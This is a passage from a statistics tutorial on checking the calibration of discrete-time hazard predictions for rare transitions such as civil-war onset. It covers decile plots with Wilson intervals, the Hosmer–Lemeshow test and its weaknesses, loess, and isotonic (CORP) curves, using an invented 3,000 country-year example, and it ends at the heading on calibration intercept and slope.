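# Calibration of discrete-time hazard predictions: decile plots, calibration intercept and slope, and the Brier score for rare transitions

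## Discrete-time hazards and what it means for them to be calibrated

A discrete-time hazard model describes when an event happens, with time divided into periods such as years, months or days. For each unit (a country, a patient, a firm) and each period, it gives the probability that the unit changes state in that period, given that it has not already done so. Political scientists fit such models to the outbreak of civil war, hospital researchers to infections, and economists to bankruptcy, retirement and the end of unemployment. The event is often rare. For example, most countries at peace in January are still at peace in December, so most predicted probabilities are a few per cent or less.

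Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model predicts a 2% probability of war for each of a thousand country-years, war should break out in about twenty of them. Nobody can check a single prediction by itself, because each country-year is recorded only as war (1) or no war (0). Analysts therefore compare predictions with outcomes over many rows of data, mostly using three tools: the decile plot, which sets predicted against observed rates in ten groups of rows; the calibration intercept and slope, which come from regressing outcomes on predictions; and the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. All three require a predicted probability and a 0 or 1 outcome for every row.

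### The hazard and the risk set

Let T be the period in which a unit makes the transition, and x the values of its predictors. The hazard in period t is

h(t|x) = P(T = t | T ≥ t, x),

the probability that the transition comes in period t, given that it has not come earlier. In continuous time a hazard is a rate and can exceed 1. In discrete time, as Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, explain, it is a conditional probability and lies between 0 and 1, which is why one can compare it directly with a frequency.

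The condition T ≥ t limits the hazard to rows in which the unit could still make the transition. A country that fell into civil war in 1994, for example, cannot fall into the same war in 1995, so it has no hazard of entry that year. The rows that meet the condition form the risk set, and the share of them in which the transition occurs is the base rate.

Berger and Schmid (2017), in *Semiparametric Regression for Discrete Time-to-Event Data*, distinguish two kinds of discrete time. Some durations are naturally counted in steps, such as the number of menstrual cycles until pregnancy. In other cases the event happens at an exact moment but the data record only the interval, as when a war is dated by year. In both cases a hazard applies to a period of a specific length, so 2% a year is a very different prediction from 2% a month. Cumulative risk over several periods has to be calculated from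 the one-period hazards.

Some units are censored, meaning that observation ends before they are seen to make the transition. Berger and Schmid's example uses data on 3,210 unemployed Americans in two-week intervals, and for 39% of them the data end before a new job begins. Excluding these people would discard the intervals in which they looked for work and did not find it, and would overstate how fast people find jobs. A hazard model keeps those intervals, but it assumes that, given the predictors, the reason a unit leaves observation is unrelated to how soon it would have made the transition.

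If a patient drops out partway through a month, the analyst must also decide whether to count that month as one without the event. Suresh and colleagues describe three conventions: count every interval in which the patient was under observation at all, count an interval only if the patient got through at least half of it, or count only complete intervals. The first can bias the estimated hazard downward when intervals are long or many patients drop out. The fitting data and the validation data (rows not used to fit the model) should follow the same convention, or the predictions will look slightly miscalibrated just because the two datasets were coded differently.

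### One unit followed for four periods

A country that enters observation in 2001 and falls into civil war in 2004 has a duration of 4 years. The hazard model represents that duration as four unit-period rows, one for each year at risk. The hazards in this example are made up.

| Year | Outcome | Hazard h | Contribution to the likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 |
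| 2002 | 0 | 0.02 | 1 − 0.02 = 0.98 |
| 2003 | 0 | 0.03 | 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 |
| 2004 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The probability that a country gets through the first three years without a transition and then makes one in the fourth is (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)h₄, here about 0.047. If the country had still been at peace when the data ended in 2004, its outcomes would be 0, 0, 0, 0, the last factor would be 1 − h₄ = 0.95, and the product would be about 0.885. A censored unit therefore differs from the others only in that its sequence of outcomes has no final 1.

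Each row contributes h to the likelihood if its outcome is 1 and 1 − h if its outcome is 0. The likelihood is the product of these contributions over all rows of all units, and it gives the probability of the observed outcomes under the model. An ordinary regression for a binary outcome that treats the rows as independent has the same likelihood, so any software that fits such a regression can fit a hazard model.

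This does not assume that a country's successive years are independent, as Suresh and colleagues state explicitly. Each factor is conditional on the unit having gone through the earlier periods without a transition, so the product follows from the definition of conditional probability. The argument covers only the rows of one unit up to its transition. It does not justify treating two neighbouring countries as independent when both are involved in the same war.

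The format adds rows but not events. Heyard, Timsit and Held (2019), in *Validation of discrete time-to-event prediction models in the presence of competing risks*, studied pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in patients on ventilators. Their 5,123 intensive-care stays became 64,164 rows, one per day of ventilation, with 341 cases of the infection. Patients could also die, come off the ventilator or catch pneumonia from another organism. These are competing events, which rule out the event under study and remove the patient from the risk set. When there are competing events, the hazard is the probability that the event of interest, rather than a competing one, happens in period t to someone still at risk.

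### Logit and complementary log-log links

A regression adds up weighted predictors, and the sum can be any number, while a hazard must stay between 0 and 1. A link function connects the two. The usual choice is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

ln(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + βx.

Here αₜ sets the baseline hazard in period t and β holds the effects of the predictors. The main alternative is the complementary log-log link:

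ln(−ln(1 − h)) = αₜ + βx.

The formula above follows from assuming that the event can happen at any moment, at some underlying rate, and that the predictors multiply this rate by e^(βx). If the baseline rate adds up to H over the period, the probability of no event during the period is exp(−H·e^(βx)). The hazard is 1 minus this probability, and setting α = ln H gives the formula. The model is thus the Cox proportional hazards model, the standard regression for continuous survival times, applied to grouped data. *Reduction techniques for survival analysis* traces discrete-time survival analysis back to this version. *Analyzing Response Times and Other Types of Time-to-Event Data*, a guide for experimental psychologists, prefers it to the logit whenever events can occur at any point within a period.

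By that argument, yearly data on wars ought to use the complementary log-log link, but most political scientists use the logit. Carter and Signorino (2010) report in *Back to the Future* that logistic regression with dummy variables or smooth curves for elapsed time became the standard method for such data after Beck, Katz and Tucker advocated it in 1998. The choice of link hardly matters for rare events. A hazard of 2% is −3.89 on the logit scale and −3.90 on the complementary log-log scale. At 14% the two values are −1.82 and −1.89, and they differ clearly only at hazards like 50%, where they are 0 and −0.37. The later checks work with either link, because one can take the logit of a predicted probability from any model.

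### Two states, two hazards

A process with two states has two hazards, one for entry and one for exit. Countries can enter and leave civil war, and people can enter and leave poverty. For civil war, countries at peace make up the risk set for entry, and countries at war make up the risk set for exit.

Beck, Epstein and colleagues (2001), in *Alternative Models of Dynamics in Binary Time-Series–Cross-Section Models*, model state failure with two equations, each with its own coefficients. The outcome y is 1 in a year of failure and 0 otherwise. The first equation gives the probability that y is 1 this year when it was 0 last year, which is the entry hazard. The second gives the probability that y is 1 when it was 1 last year, and 1 minus this is the exit hazard. Estimating the two together yields the same coefficients as fitting two separate event-history models. A popular shortcut is to use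 a single equation with last year's state as an added predictor. This lets the constant differ between the two states but forces every other coefficient to be the same in both. Beck and colleagues think this may sometimes be true but "should be a conclusion, not an assumption".

Models of who is poor in a given year restrict the probabilities of entering and leaving poverty. In *The Specification of Dynamic Discrete-Time Two-State Panel Data Models*, Gørgens and Hyslop (2019) show how to test these restrictions and, using data on 5,248 people over twenty years, strongly reject them. Their separate coefficients for entry and exit give a sense of why. In a single equation, whatever raises the chance of becoming poor also raises the chance of staying poor. Their estimates for spells that began during the study roughly fit this pattern for people in households headed by a woman, who have a higher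 hazard of entry (a coefficient of 0.88) and a lower hazard of exit (−0.82). But people aged 18 to 24 have higher hazards of both entry (0.11) and exit (0.17) than those aged 25 to 54, which does not fit a single equation.

Coding can also cause confusion about the risk set. Researchers modeling onset often take a yearly indicator of war and recode years of ongoing war as zero. Beiser-McGrath (2015), in *Estimating Onsets of Binary Events in Panel Data*, points out that a zero can then mean either that a country stayed at peace or that it was already at war, and shows that this biases the coefficients. The zeros for ongoing war would also distort a calibration check, because they lower the observed rate by adding rows in which onset could not have happened.

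### Calibration and discrimination

In the documentation of CalibrationCurves, a package for the statistical language R that CRAN distributes, the formal definition of calibration is that the probability of the event, given the prediction, equals the prediction. For hazards, with ĥ as the predicted hazard of a row, this becomes

P(T = t | T ≥ t, ĥ = p) = p for every value p that the model predicts.

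In *Assessing the Calibration of Subdistribution Hazard Models in Discrete Time*, Berger and Schmid (2020) apply the idea to validation data and give weight only to rows where the unit is at risk.

Discrimination, a separate property from calibration, is how well the predictions rank rows with the event above rows without it. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen row with the event has a higher prediction than a randomly chosen row without it, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

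The AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Suppose three groups of 1,000 country-years have correct hazards of 0.5%, 1% and 4%, so that we expect 55 wars. A model that doubles every hazard, to 1%, 2% and 8%, keeps the same order and therefore the same AUC, but it predicts 110 wars and is wrong by a factor of two everywhere. Conversely, a model that assigns every country-year the base rate is calibrated in the sense of the definition above, but it doesn't distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones.

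Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had validated on 2 million patients. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham 206. Choosing on AUC alone would therefore mean treating nearly twice as many men, because NICE Framingham overestimates their risk. Systematic reviews nonetheless find that researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination. A recent example is a score for predicting response to electroconvulsive therapy. *Beyond discrimination*, a comment from July 2026, criticises the score's developers for reporting how well it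 ranks patients but not whether its probabilities are accurate.

### Four levels of calibration

People use "calibrated" for different degrees of agreement between predictions and outcomes, which causes much confusion. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) set out four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the overall event rate. A model can pass while predicting too many wars in dangerous countries and too few in safe ones, as long as the errors cancel.

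Weak calibration also requires the right spread, with predictions that are neither too extreme nor too moderate overall. This corresponds to a calibration intercept of 0 and a calibration slope of 1. A model can meet both conditions and still be miscalibrated in a pattern that the intercept and slope don't capture. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a biomarker, then fitted a model that used the biomarker without the logarithm. On those same patients, the intercept and slope were perfect, but a flexible curve of observed against predicted risk deviated from the diagonal.

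Moderate calibration, which is what most people mean by "calibration", is the property defined by the formula above. Among rows with a predicted hazard of 2%, the event happens in 2%, and the same holds at every other predicted value. Analysts check this with smooth curves or by grouping rows with similar predictions.

Strong calibration requires the predicted hazard to be right for every combination of predictor values. Moderate calibration requires it to be right only on average among rows with the same prediction. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* notes that the two can differ when different predictor values lead to the same prediction. Suppose a model predicts 2% for both poor democracies and rich autocracies, whose true hazards are 1% and 3%. If the two kinds of country are equally common, the event rate among rows with a prediction of 2% is 2%, so the model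 is moderately calibrated at that prediction even though it is wrong about every country in the group. Van Calster and colleagues produced the same effect in 10 million simulated patients by making two coefficients too large and two too small. The calibration curve lay on the diagonal, but the individual predictor patterns were scattered around it.

They call strong calibration utopian. It would require a model with the correct functional form (including all nonlinear effects and interactions), coefficients free of estimation error, and predictors measured without systematic error. It would not require the model to include every relevant predictor. A model can be strongly calibrated given its variables, even if an omitted variable would separate the cases it assigns a 2% risk into lower-risk and higher-risk groups.

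Their case for settling on the moderate level rests on a proof about decisions. Suppose someone acts whenever the predicted hazard exceeds a threshold c. Choosing c implies a rate of exchange, under which one false alarm costs c/(1 − c) times what one correct alarm gains; at c = 0.2, four false alarms cancel one correct alarm. In rows with prediction p, a moderately calibrated model has an event rate of p, so the average net gain from acting is

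p − (1 − p)·c/(1 − c) = (p − c)/(1 − c),

which is positive exactly when p is above c. Following such a model therefore does no worse, on average, than acting on every case or on none. Weak calibration carries no such guarantee.

### Why a model's own data are a poor test

A logistic model with an intercept, fitted by maximum likelihood, always matches the average event rate in the data that produced it. With y for a row's outcome and ĥ for its fitted hazard, the logarithm of the likelihood is the sum over rows of y·ln ĥ + (1 − y)·ln(1 − ĥ). Under the logit link, the derivative of this sum with respect to the intercept simplifies to Σ(y − ĥ). At the maximum the derivative is zero, hence

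Σy = Σĥ.

The observed and expected numbers of events are equal, however bad the predictors are. If the model has a separate intercept for each year, they are also equal within each year.

The same algebra delivers the next level. The derivative for each predictor's coefficient gives Σx(y − ĥ) = 0, and since the fitted logit is just a weighted sum of the intercept and the predictors, Σ logit(ĥ)·(y − ĥ) is also zero. These are exactly the conditions under which a regression of the outcomes on the fitted logits returns an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The model is weakly calibrated on its own data by construction. (With the complementary log-log link the match is close but inexact, because each difference y − ĥ then carries a weight of −ln(1 − ĥ)/ĥ, which is 1.01 at a hazard of 2% and 1.08 at 14%.)

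The identity does not hold in new data, as another simulation by Van Calster and colleagues shows. They drew 100 patients from a population in which half have the event. By chance, 56 of the 100 had it, so a model fitted to them had to predict 56% on average. Although the model had the correct form, on 10,000 new patients from the same population it predicted 55% on average when 49% had the event, and its calibration slope fell to 0.80. The original 100 patients could not have revealed either problem, so checking the average and the spread requires validation data. Heyard and colleagues recommend using patients from a later period or a different hospital.

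### A running example

In this invented example, a model fitted to earlier years predicts the hazard of civil war onset in 3,000 later country-years, all at risk. War breaks out in 60 of them, a base rate of 2%. The country-years are sorted by predicted hazard and split into ten groups of 300. To keep the arithmetic simple, every country-year in a group has the same predicted hazard, so the expected number of events in each group is 300 times that hazard.

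| Group | At-risk rows | Predicted hazard (%) | Expected events | Observed events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 2 | 300 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 3 | 300 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 300 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 6 | 300 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 7 | 300 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 5 |
| 8 | 300 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 8 |
| 9 | 300 | 4.4 | 13.2 | 12 |
| 10 | 300 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 22 |
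| Total | 3,000 | | 73.8 | 60 |

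## Decile plots and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test

In a decile plot, each of the ten equal-sized groups of rows becomes one point, with its mean predicted hazard on the horizontal axis and its observed event rate on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points lie close to the diagonal, where the two are equal. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test combines the same ten comparisons into a single statistic and a p-value.

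### Building the plot

In their tutorial on discrete-time models, Berger and Schmid construct the plot in four steps:

1. Use the fitted model to predict a hazard for every at-risk row.
2. Sort the rows by predicted hazard.
3. Cut the sorted list at percentiles, usually into ten or twenty groups of equal size.
4. In each group, calculate the mean predicted hazard and the observed event rate (events divided by rows), and plot the second against the first.

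The tutorial applies this to the same rows of unemployment data it used to fit the model, and the points lie near the diagonal. This is weak evidence of calibration, because a logistic model matches its own data in average and spread by construction. Berger and Schmid (2020) restate the method for validation data, where this match is not guaranteed.

The sorting applies to rows, so one unit can fall into different groups in different periods. Suppose a country has a predicted hazard of 0.3% in 2001, 2.3% in 2005 and 14% in 2008, as a political crisis builds. In the running example its 2001 row would belong to group 3, its 2005 row to group 8 and its 2008 row to group 10. A medical decile plot usually works differently, because each patient has one prediction and stays in one group. Here the top group contains the most dangerous country-years, and a country that stays dangerous for a decade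 can supply ten of them. (Such rows are not independent, which makes the intervals below too narrow.)

In the running example, plotted on axes from 0 to 15%, nine points lie close to the diagonal, each with an observed rate within half a percentage point of the prediction. The tenth point is far to the right, with a prediction of 14% but an observed rate of 7.3%, about half the height of the diagonal there. The model predicted 42 wars in this group, and 22 occurred.

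Each point is an average over a group, so errors that cancel within the group don't show. In real data, the top tenth of the rows might have predictions from 6% to 50%, and a model could be too low at one end and too high at the other. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data*, a 2026 study of such tests, lists the related criticism that cases in the same decile may have quite different predictor values.

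Software makes some of these choices for the user. The R function *calPlot*, documented by Welchowski and Berger, sets the number of groups using a skewness-adjusted version of Sturges' rule, a formula for histograms. The basic rule gives about 13 groups for 3,000 rows, whether those rows contain 60 events or 1,000. The function can also smooth the group rates towards one half. This option is off by default and should stay off when events are rare. The textbook version adds one imaginary event and one imaginary non-event to each group, which would double the rate in a group with one war in 300 rows, from 0.33% to 0.66%.

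### Intervals around the points

An observed rate based on one or two events is very uncertain, which a point alone doesn't show. A binomial interval shows the range of hazards compatible with the count. The Wilson interval, a good choice for small counts, contains every hazard p for which the observed number of events is within 1.96 standard deviations of the expected number, np. The more familiar interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, would run from −0.3% to 1.0% in the bottom group, even though a hazard can't be negative.

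| Group | Predicted hazard (%) | Observed rate (%) | Wilson 95% interval (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.06 to 1.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.06 to 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.18 to 2.4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.18 to 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.34 to 2.9 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.52 to 3.4 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.71 to 3.8 |
| 8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 1.4 to 5.2 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.3 to 6.9 |
| 10 | 14.0 | 7.3 | 4.9 to 10.9 |

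Only the top group's 95% interval excludes its prediction. With ten such intervals, a perfectly calibrated model would still have about a 40% chance of at least one miss, so a single miss is not alarming in itself. But this miss is large enough that the prediction also falls outside a 99.5% interval (4.1% to 12.7%), which adjusts for checking ten groups.

The bottom interval is wide relative to the prediction. It includes the predicted 0.1% but also 1.5%, which is fifteen times as high, so we can't tell from the data whether the model is right about the safest countries or badly wrong.

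For rare events, the precision of a group's rate depends almost entirely on its number of events. The relative standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of that number, so it is about 21% with 22 events and 100% with one. Estimating a rate to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 100 events. Doing this in all ten groups would take about 1,000 events, and few studies of rare transitions have that many.

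A group with no events is still informative. *Honest calibration assessment for binary outcome predictions* (Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues, 2022) uses exact binomial limits, which for such a group give a lower limit of zero and an upper limit above zero. For 0 events in 300 rows, the upper limit of the exact 95% interval is 1.2%. This result would be evidence against a prediction of 3%, which implies nine events. It would provide almost no evidence about a prediction of 0.1%, because a group of this size with that true hazard has no events 74% of the time.

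### The crowded corner

When events are rare, most of the points fall in the lower left corner of the plot. In the running example, eight of the ten points lie within less than 3% of the plot's area. The same happens in Berger and Schmid's plot for a model of pneumonia in intensive care (the model predicts a variant of the hazard that keeps patients in the risk set after a competing event). All but the top two of the twenty groups have hazards below 0.5%. Berger and Schmid judge the agreement satisfactory, but most of the points could have revealed only a gross error. The full data contain 158 infections and the validation sample was a fifth of the patients, so it would have had about 32 infections, or an average of fewer than two per group.

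Logarithmic axes spread out the points in the corner and show ratios as distances, so a prediction that is twice the observed rate is equally far from the diagonal at 0.2% and at 20%. In the running example, they make it easier to see that the first eight points lie above the diagonal and the last two below it. The model seems to predict too little for safe countries and too much for dangerous ones, a pattern that the calibration slope measures. But the bottom point, where the observed rate is more than three times the predicted rate, now looks worse than the top one, even though it is based on a single war. Intervals are therefore more important on logarithmic axes than on ordinary ones. Logarithmic axes also cannot show a rate of zero, so groups without events need a separate mark at the lower edge, with a line up to the upper limit of the interval.

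Another remedy is to use finer groups at the top, where most events happen. For instance, an analyst could keep the first nine deciles and divide the tenth into three. This can show whether the overprediction affects the whole decile or only the highest predictions.

Forming groups with equal numbers of events gives every point about the same relative precision. Equalising the expected number of events is safer than equalising the observed number, because cut points that depend on the outcomes undermine the binomial intervals. In the running example, which has 73.8 expected wars, one could combine groups 1 to 8 (18.6 expected), keep group 9 (13.2) and divide group 10 into three parts (14 each). The combined group has a mean prediction of 0.78% and an observed rate of 1.08%, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.6%. This interval is much narrower than any of the eight it replaces, but the single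 point now covers predictions from 0.1% to 2.3%.

### The Hosmer–Lemeshow statistic

David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow proposed their test in 1980, and it became the standard formal check because most statistical packages include it. For group k, let nₖ be the number of rows, pₖ the mean predicted hazard, eₖ = nₖpₖ the expected number of events and oₖ the observed number. The statistic is

C = Σ (oₖ − eₖ)² / [nₖpₖ(1 − pₖ)].

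The numerator is the squared gap between observed and expected events. The denominator is the variance of a binomial count with hazard pₖ, so each term measures the gap relative to the variation expected by chance. Many textbooks write each term in the algebraically equivalent form (oₖ − eₖ)²/eₖ + (oₖ − eₖ)²/(nₖ − eₖ), where the first part is for events and the second for non-events.

On validation data, if the model is calibrated and the expected counts are large, each term behaves like the square of a standard normal variable, and the sum of g terms follows a chi-squared distribution with g degrees of freedom. *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) explains that on the data used for fitting, the reference distribution has g − 2 degrees of freedom because the model has already adapted to the outcomes. Hosmer and Lemeshow found the value g − 2 by simulation.

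In the running example, the top group contributes (22 − 42)²/36.12 = 11.1, the bottom group contributes (1 − 0.3)²/0.30 = 1.6, and the other eight add 4.0 between them, for a total of about 16.7. With ten degrees of freedom, the 5% critical value is 18.3 and the p-value is 0.08. The test therefore does not reject calibration, even though the model predicts nearly twice the true number of wars in the top group, which matters most.

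The test misses this because it spreads its attention over ten groups. On its own, the top group is 3.3 standard deviations from its prediction, which has a p-value of about 0.001. The other nine groups add little to the statistic but raise the critical value from 3.8 to 18.3. (Software that assumes fitting data would use eight degrees of freedom, for which the critical value is 15.5, and would reject. The right conclusion would then follow from the wrong calculation.)

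The chi-squared distribution is also a poor approximation here. A common rule of thumb is that each group should have at least five expected events, and seven of the ten groups have fewer. The bottom group has 0.3 expected events, so it contributes 0.3 to the statistic if no war occurs, 1.6 if one does and 9.6 if two do. A second war among its 300 country-years would have raised the total to 24.8 and lowered the p-value to 0.006. The test would then have rejected the model because of one additional war, although it did not reject the model for predicting twenty too many wars in the top group.

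Analysts usually fix this by merging sparse groups. If groups 1 to 7 become one group, with 11.7 expected and 18 observed wars, every group has more than five expected wars. The statistic is then 14.8 with four degrees of freedom, and p is 0.005. If the analyst instead uses five groups of 600 rows rather than ten of 300, p is 0.017. The result depends on how the analyst groups the rows, even though the predictions and outcomes are the same.

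### Objections, and what the modified tests answer

This dependence on grouping is the oldest objection to the test. Henzi and colleagues demonstrated it with data on 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan, 22% of whom defaulted. They fitted a logistic model to part of the data, recalibrated its predictions on a second part and tested them on the remaining 6,000 people. They ran the test on this single set of predictions in 80 ways, using five binning rules and between 5 and 20 groups, and got p-values ranging from 0.00 to 0.91.

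Some of this range comes from tied predictions, which recalibration had made common. The test rejected calibration every time under the rule that orders tied cases with the defaulters first, but never under the two quantile rules that keep tied cases together. The instability may therefore be partly avoidable, but ties are also common in hazard models with a few categorical predictors, and users rarely know how their software breaks them.

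Groups of equal width are a poor alternative for rare events. They divide the scale at 10%, 20% and so on, which would put 2,700 of the running example's 3,000 rows into the first group, 300 into the second and none into the other eight. Published studies often don't report which type of grouping they used. *Performance of critical care prognostic scoring systems in low and middle-income countries*, a systematic review, found 82 evaluations that reported calibration, 35 of which gave a Hosmer–Lemeshow result without specifying the grouping.

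Sample size also makes the test hard to interpret. Suppose a model's predictions are all too high by the same proportion, so that it predicts 2.1% where the truth is 2.0%. This error would hardly matter for most purposes. It would add about 0.2 to the statistic in the 3,000 rows of the running example, but nearly 20 in 300,000 rows, where the test would usually reject. A small p-value can therefore result from a serious error in a small dataset or a trivial one in a large dataset.

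Two modifications address the test's sensitivity to very large samples. Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow himself kept the statistic but compared it with a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which allows for a certain amount of miscalibration. The null hypothesis is then that the miscalibration is no larger than this amount, rather than exactly zero. Lai and Liu proposed applying the test to a smaller sample of standard size drawn from the full dataset. Neither change helps when most groups have only one or two expected events.

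The statistic also doesn't show whether the model overpredicts or underpredicts, because it squares the differences, and the total doesn't show which group is responsible. Analysts who report the test should include a table of the ten contributions, which solves most of this problem. They can also use a calibration belt, a band around a flexible curve fitted to the logits of the predictions. *What every intensivist should know about prognostic scoring systems and risk-adjusted mortality* explains that the belt shows the direction and size of the deviations and the range of risk in which they occur.

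Many users also misread a large p-value. *The prognostic value of DIC score combined with lactate*, a study of patients with cirrhosis and bleeding, takes p > 0.05 to mean that calibration is good. The running example passes by that standard. Users can also explain away a small p-value. In *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification*, a study of kidney injury in sepsis, the test gave p = 0.11 on the training patients and p = 0.002 on the validation patients. The researchers attributed the second result partly to the test's sensitivity to sample size and grouping, and considered the model adequately calibrated. They may be right, but the test provides little evidence about calibration if users accept only the results that agree with them.

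The best argument for the test is that it rarely rejects correct models when its conditions hold. In *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) compared more than twenty tests on simulated data, with 10,000 repetitions per scenario. The decile version rejected correct models about 5% of the time, the intended rate, while several other classical tests rejected far too many. But it detected fewer wrong models than the best alternatives, especially when the errors were subtle. Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested models on the data used to fit them, and the median predicted probability was 6% even in their most skewed scenario. The results may therefore not apply to validation data with a base rate of 2%.

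Henzi and colleagues propose a more radical replacement based on e-values. An e-value is the factor by which someone would multiply their money by betting against calibration, under rules that give no expected profit if the model is calibrated. A value of 20 corresponds to rejection at the 5% level. Their method estimates a calibration curve on half the data and uses it to bet on the other half, so it needs no fixed groups. For the recalibrated Taiwanese predictions, the e-value was just over 20. A smoother recalibration gave an e-value of about 6, which is weak evidence of miscalibration.

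The drawback is lower power. They recommend the method for samples of more than 2,000, but about 38% of cases in their simulations had the event. At a base rate of 2%, a sample of 2,000 has only 40 events. Ebrahim and El-Kotory also found that this test almost never rejected correct models but failed to reject many incorrect ones.

### Smooth curves

A smooth calibration curve avoids grouping the predictions. The most common method is loess, or local regression. To estimate the event rate at a predicted hazard of 3%, loess fits a simple regression to rows with predictions near 3%, giving the closest rows the most weight. Repeating this across the range of predictions produces a curve, which the analyst compares with the diagonal.

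Ebrahim and El-Kotory give an example in which a loess curve seems to detect a misfit that most tests miss. They fitted a model of low birth weight to 188 births, 58 of them with low weight, and left out two interactions that earlier researchers had found in the data. The model passed the Hosmer–Lemeshow test (p = 0.26) and most of the others, but the loess curve waved above and below the diagonal. Adding the interactions brought the curve back to the diagonal, which they take as proof that the waves were real. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because extra terms tend to improve a model's fit to the same 188 births whether or not the effects are real. Checking both models on new births would have been a better test.

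Loess requires choosing a window instead of groups. A narrow window makes the curve jump at individual events, while a wide one averages over rows with very different hazards. Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues point out that such tuning choices can cause instability, much as bins do.

Rare events make the choice harder, since a window of fixed width contains thousands of rows near zero and perhaps a dozen at the upper end. Smoothing against the logit of the prediction helps to even out these counts, but it can't make up for missing data. The running example has no predictions between 4.4% and 14%, so any curve drawn across that gap reflects the smoother's assumptions. A local linear fit can even fall below zero where events are scarce. Analysts should therefore mark where the rows and events lie along the axis, so that readers can see which parts of the curve are based on data.

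### Isotonic regression and the CORP method

Isotonic regression assumes only that the event rate never falls as the prediction rises. In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020) based a calibration plot on it that they call CORP, for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

The algorithm starts with the rows in order of predicted hazard and treats each distinct prediction as a block. If a block has a higher event rate than the next one, the algorithm merges them and calculates the event rate of the combined rows. It repeats this until the rates never fall from one block to the next. Suppose five rows with increasing predictions have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The second row has a higher rate than the third, so they merge into a block with a rate of 1/2. This is higher than the fourth row's rate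 of 0, so the fourth row joins the block and the rate falls to 1/3. The final curve is 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1.

The flat stretches are in effect bins, but the data determine their number and position. No non-decreasing curve fits the outcomes better by either the Brier score or the likelihood. In the running example, the ten observed rates never fall from one group to the next, so CORP gives the same ten points as the decile plot. If group 5 had had one war instead of three, the algorithm would have merged groups 3, 4 and 5 into one block with five wars in 900 rows, a rate of 0.56%.

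Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan developed CORP because conventional plots changed with the choice of bins. For one set of 86 rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, the conventional plot looked very different with 9, 10 and 11 bins. CORP always produces the same curve from the same data. In their simulations, it also estimated the true curve more accurately than every binning rule they tried, at all sample sizes. They add a consistency band around the diagonal, which shows how far the curve would stray by chance if the model were calibrated, and a confidence band around the estimated curve, which shows where the true curve may lie. Both bands assume that cases are independent, or at least exchangeable.

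Because the method is so flexible, its error falls slowly as data are added. When nearly every prediction is different, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of rows, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary average.

Sparse data distort the curve most at its ends. At the low end, the estimate is exactly zero until the first row with an event, which may be hundreds of rows in when transitions are rare. At the high end, the curve reaches 100% if the row with the highest prediction has an event. Henzi and colleagues address this in their own test by adding half an event and half a non-event to each block.

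The assumption that the curve never falls can also be false. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that isotonic regression then gives only a suboptimal correction. For example, a model might assign its highest hazards to countries that have a strong peacekeeping force and are fairly safe. Isotonic regression would average them with the group with the next-highest predictions, and the only sign of the reversal would be a long flat stretch in the fitted curve.

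Dimitriadis, Dümbgen and colleagues built stricter confidence bands on the same assumption. Their band contains the whole true curve with 95% confidence, in samples of any size. An analyst can therefore conclude that the model's error is smaller than some tolerable amount, which the Hosmer–Lemeshow test can never show. For a large set of births, the test clearly rejected a model of low birth weight, but the band included the diagonal everywhere and was narrow at low risks.

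The bands need at least 5,000 observations to be usefully narrow, because they allow for error in every possible block of neighbouring predictions. In the running example, with only ten distinct predictions, the upper limit for the top group is just below 14%, so the band detects the overprediction. If all 3,000 predictions were different, the same formula would give a limit of at least about 19%, and the band would not detect the overprediction. Rounding the predictions to a coarser grid narrows the bands but removes some detail from the curve.

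## The calibration intercept and slope

On logarithmic axes, the decile plot of the running example suggested that the model's predictions are too low for safe countries and too high for dangerous ones. The calibration intercept and slope quantify this kind of pattern. The intercept measures whether the predictions are too high or too low overall, and the slope measures whether they are too spread out or too bunched together. Both come from a regression on the individual rows, so the analyst does not have to choose groups.

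### Cox's recalibration model

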